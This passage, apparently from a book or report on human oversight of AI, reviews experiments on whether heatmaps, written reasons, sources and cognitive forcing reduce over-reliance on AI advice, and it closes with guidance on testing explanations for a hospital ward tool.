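Online volunteers judging beer reviews have less knowledge and less at stake than doctors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each saw written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination.

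The clinicians did two cases alone and then six with an AI model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased version gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

Alone, they were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with the model.

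| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that a biased model's heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. Instead, clinicians kept diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, and the heatmaps made no significant difference.

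One possible reason is that heatmaps take a lot of interpretation. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to realise that the model is responding to low bone density, that this indicates age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had a much easier task because they had an explicit rule that asthma lowered the risk. The plain sentence "this prediction depends on the patient's age" might have worked better than a heatmap, but the study didn't test it.

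It was also an online survey, and the participants may have been less careful than they would be with real patients. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of specialists in reading scans, who might understand heatmaps better. That study also found little benefit. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, which is a reason for caution about positive results too, such as the one in Hatherley's defence of explanations, where radiologists did better with heatmaps.

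### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the system gave explanations had no significant effect on either comparison. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. In one study, an AI was 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds and people were 81% accurate, but together they reached 90%. When the same researchers tested detection of fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and together they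 reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

The evidence isn't strong enough to support Vaccaro and colleagues' conclusion that researchers may want to put less effort into explanations. Their analysis groups very different explanations together, so the effects of useful and harmful ones could cancel out. The results also varied enormously between experiments, mostly for reasons they couldn't identify. They expect the effect of explanations to depend on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check. Their result is good evidence that adding just any explanation won't reliably improve decisions, but it doesn't rule out that a particular kind does.

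### Making it cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that some explanations help users make better decisions. They argue that users choose, perhaps unconsciously, between accepting the AI's answer and making the effort to check it, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

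In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Solving a maze that size alone is slow, but following a highlighted line through it is fairly quick. When participants got the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"), they over-relied as much as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

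Money mattered too. People over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Some rough arithmetic shows why. If the AI is wrong one time in five, always accepting its answer loses an average of

0.2 × 50 cents = 10 cents per maze

At one cent per maze, the loss is only a fifth of a cent, so someone who values the effort of checking at five cents should check in the first case but not in this one. A loan officer with ninety seconds per file faces much the same choice, and her bank can change it by giving her more time or better explanations.

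The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, and anyone can recognise a wall. When a model recommends refusing a loan for a bad reason, the user may see nothing wrong on the screen.

### Making users think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to change how people used explanations rather than the explanations themselves. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar but healthier one. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It was wrong a quarter of the time because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

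Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Researchers call these three measures "cognitive forcing". The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to replace.

| Condition | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
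| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI from 64% to 48%, but people without the AI still did much better on the meals it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that cognitive forcing also made people less likely to accept correct advice.

The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations were useful, because everyone who had the AI could see them. It does show that the timing of advice can matter. Penda's clinicians in Nairobi also made their own decisions before AI Consult commented on them. However, people tend to dislike the designs that help them most. Participants did worse on the meals the system got wrong when they trusted it more and said they would like to use it often. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that forcing can reduce performance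 if it is too disruptive.

### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld think one principle explains most of these results. An explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and showing how the AI reached the answer usually doesn't do that.

They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but seconds to check. A user can immediately check an AI's answer that Einstein was born in Ulm if the AI highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia. But if the AI highlights three enthusiastic sentences in a film review, she can't tell from them whether the review is positive, because it may end by calling the film terrible. The highlighting could therefore mislead her even if it accurately shows what the AI based its answer on.

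To support this, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In 24, they judged that the explanation did not allow verification, and they could not credit it with making the person and the AI together better than either alone in any of these. In the other five it did, and all five teams beat both the person and the AI. The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld designed their theory to explain existing results, and deciding what counts as "verifiable" takes some judgment. For example, they put written arguments for logic questions in one group and those for trivia answers in the other.

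The maze experiments, which are among the 29, support them most directly. These experiments also suggest an addition to the theory. The written path contained everything needed to verify the answer, but it didn't help because following it took too much effort.

The results of Buçinca's meal study fit the theory less well. Participants could have compared the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph and noticed that, say, the rice was missing. Most of those who saw the explanation right away missed such mistakes. So an explanation that makes checking possible may still not help users who have no particular reason to check.

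Jabbour's results count against an exception that Fok and Weld allowed, which was that an explanation might sometimes expose a fatal flaw, as when a model for diagnosing lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. Jabbour's team tested a very similar case, and the clinicians mostly kept trusting the model.

MITRE's definition of "explainable" requires an accurate account of what led to the output. But Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation can still contain a proof that the answer is right. In MITRE's terms, a justifiable recommendation may therefore be more useful than an explainable one, as long as the user can check the justification.

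But loan officers and nurses often can't verify a recommendation, whatever the explanation, because it depends on a prediction. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant's debts are high, but not that he will default. A nurse can check an oxygen reading, but can't yet check whether the patient will get worse overnight. They have to judge for themselves how well the facts support the prediction.

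### Written reasons and sources from language models

The question is more pressing for language models, because their answers usually include reasons even when users don't ask for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had generated Theta's responses in advance with real AI products. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

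| Response included | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Minutes spent when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's experiment. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. That fits the verification theory well, although people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Sources also slowed people down, by half a minute when the answer was wrong.

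Some explanations contradicted their own answers. In one response, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations did so, and the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

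Which kind of response is best depends on how often the model is wrong. With half of the answers wrong, people who saw only sources were right 52.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for those who saw only explanations. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be

sources only: 0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8% = 69.2%

explanation only: 0.9 × 78.2% + 0.1 × 17.2% = 72.1%

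Explanations would now be slightly better because people would have far more right answers to accept. Both groups would do much worse than someone who accepted everything. These results aren't forecasts, since people would probably trust a better model more, but they show why a tester can't apply one overall result to a system with a different error rate.

A newer experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), showed a similar pattern. Written explanations increased acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the paper, these results should not be treated as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

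These recent studies mostly confirm the older ones. Fluent written reasons persuade people but don't reliably help them catch mistakes. The encouraging new result is about providing sources, but it comes from members of the public answering trivia questions. A doctor may be better at judging whether a cited guideline supports the advice, or may have no time to open it.

### What a null result means

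A test can find no significant difference between users who see reasons and users who don't, even if the reasons have an effect. In Jabbour's study, clinicians with the biased model did 2.3 percentage points better if they had heatmaps, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have made performance slightly worse or recovered more than half of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, but the study is good evidence that they didn't recover the full 11.3.

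To get a more precise answer, the tester needs enough wrong recommendations as well as enough people. A common rule of thumb for the number of decisions in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average rate across the two groups and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives the test about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Suppose nurses using the ward tool reverse 50% of wrong orders without seeing reasons, and the hospital hopes to reach 60% with them. To detect that improvement, it needs about 400 wrong orders per group, or about 1,600 if the improvement is only five points. Decisions by the same nurse tend to resemble each other, so the real numbers are higher. If the tool is 90% accurate, collecting 400 wrong orders would take about 4,000 orders in ordinary use. The hospital will probably add extra mistakes, but nurses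 who notice how often the tool is wrong may become more suspicious than they would be on the ward.

Whether explanations help also depends on the task. If Vasconcelos and colleagues had used only small and medium mazes, they would have reported that explanations don't reduce over-reliance. A hospital could wrongly reach the same conclusion if it tested only pairs of patients whose order any nurse can see at a glance. It should include cases that are hard to judge unaided but easier to check with the right information.

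A null result also applies only to the type of explanation tested. We can infer little from Jabbour's heatmaps about a list of readings with their times, and little from either about links to guidelines.

It helps to add a group that sees an obvious warning, like the blue path in the maze. For the ward tool, this could be "oxygen reading seven hours old" in large red letters. If nurses ignore even that, they may be too rushed or may not feel free to depart from the list, and better reasons won't help until that changes. If they act on the warning but not on the tool's usual reasons, the reasons are more likely to be the problem.

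A hospital that wants to count explanations as a safety control needs evidence that they work. If a small trial is inconclusive, the hospital can keep the explanations on the screen, but its assurance case should rely on something else, such as the guard that removes the list when readings are too old. If a large trial with nurses in realistic shifts rules out any worthwhile benefit, the hospital can stop refining that kind of explanation for nurses. Its engineers may still need the same explanations to find faults in the model, a use the trial didn't test.
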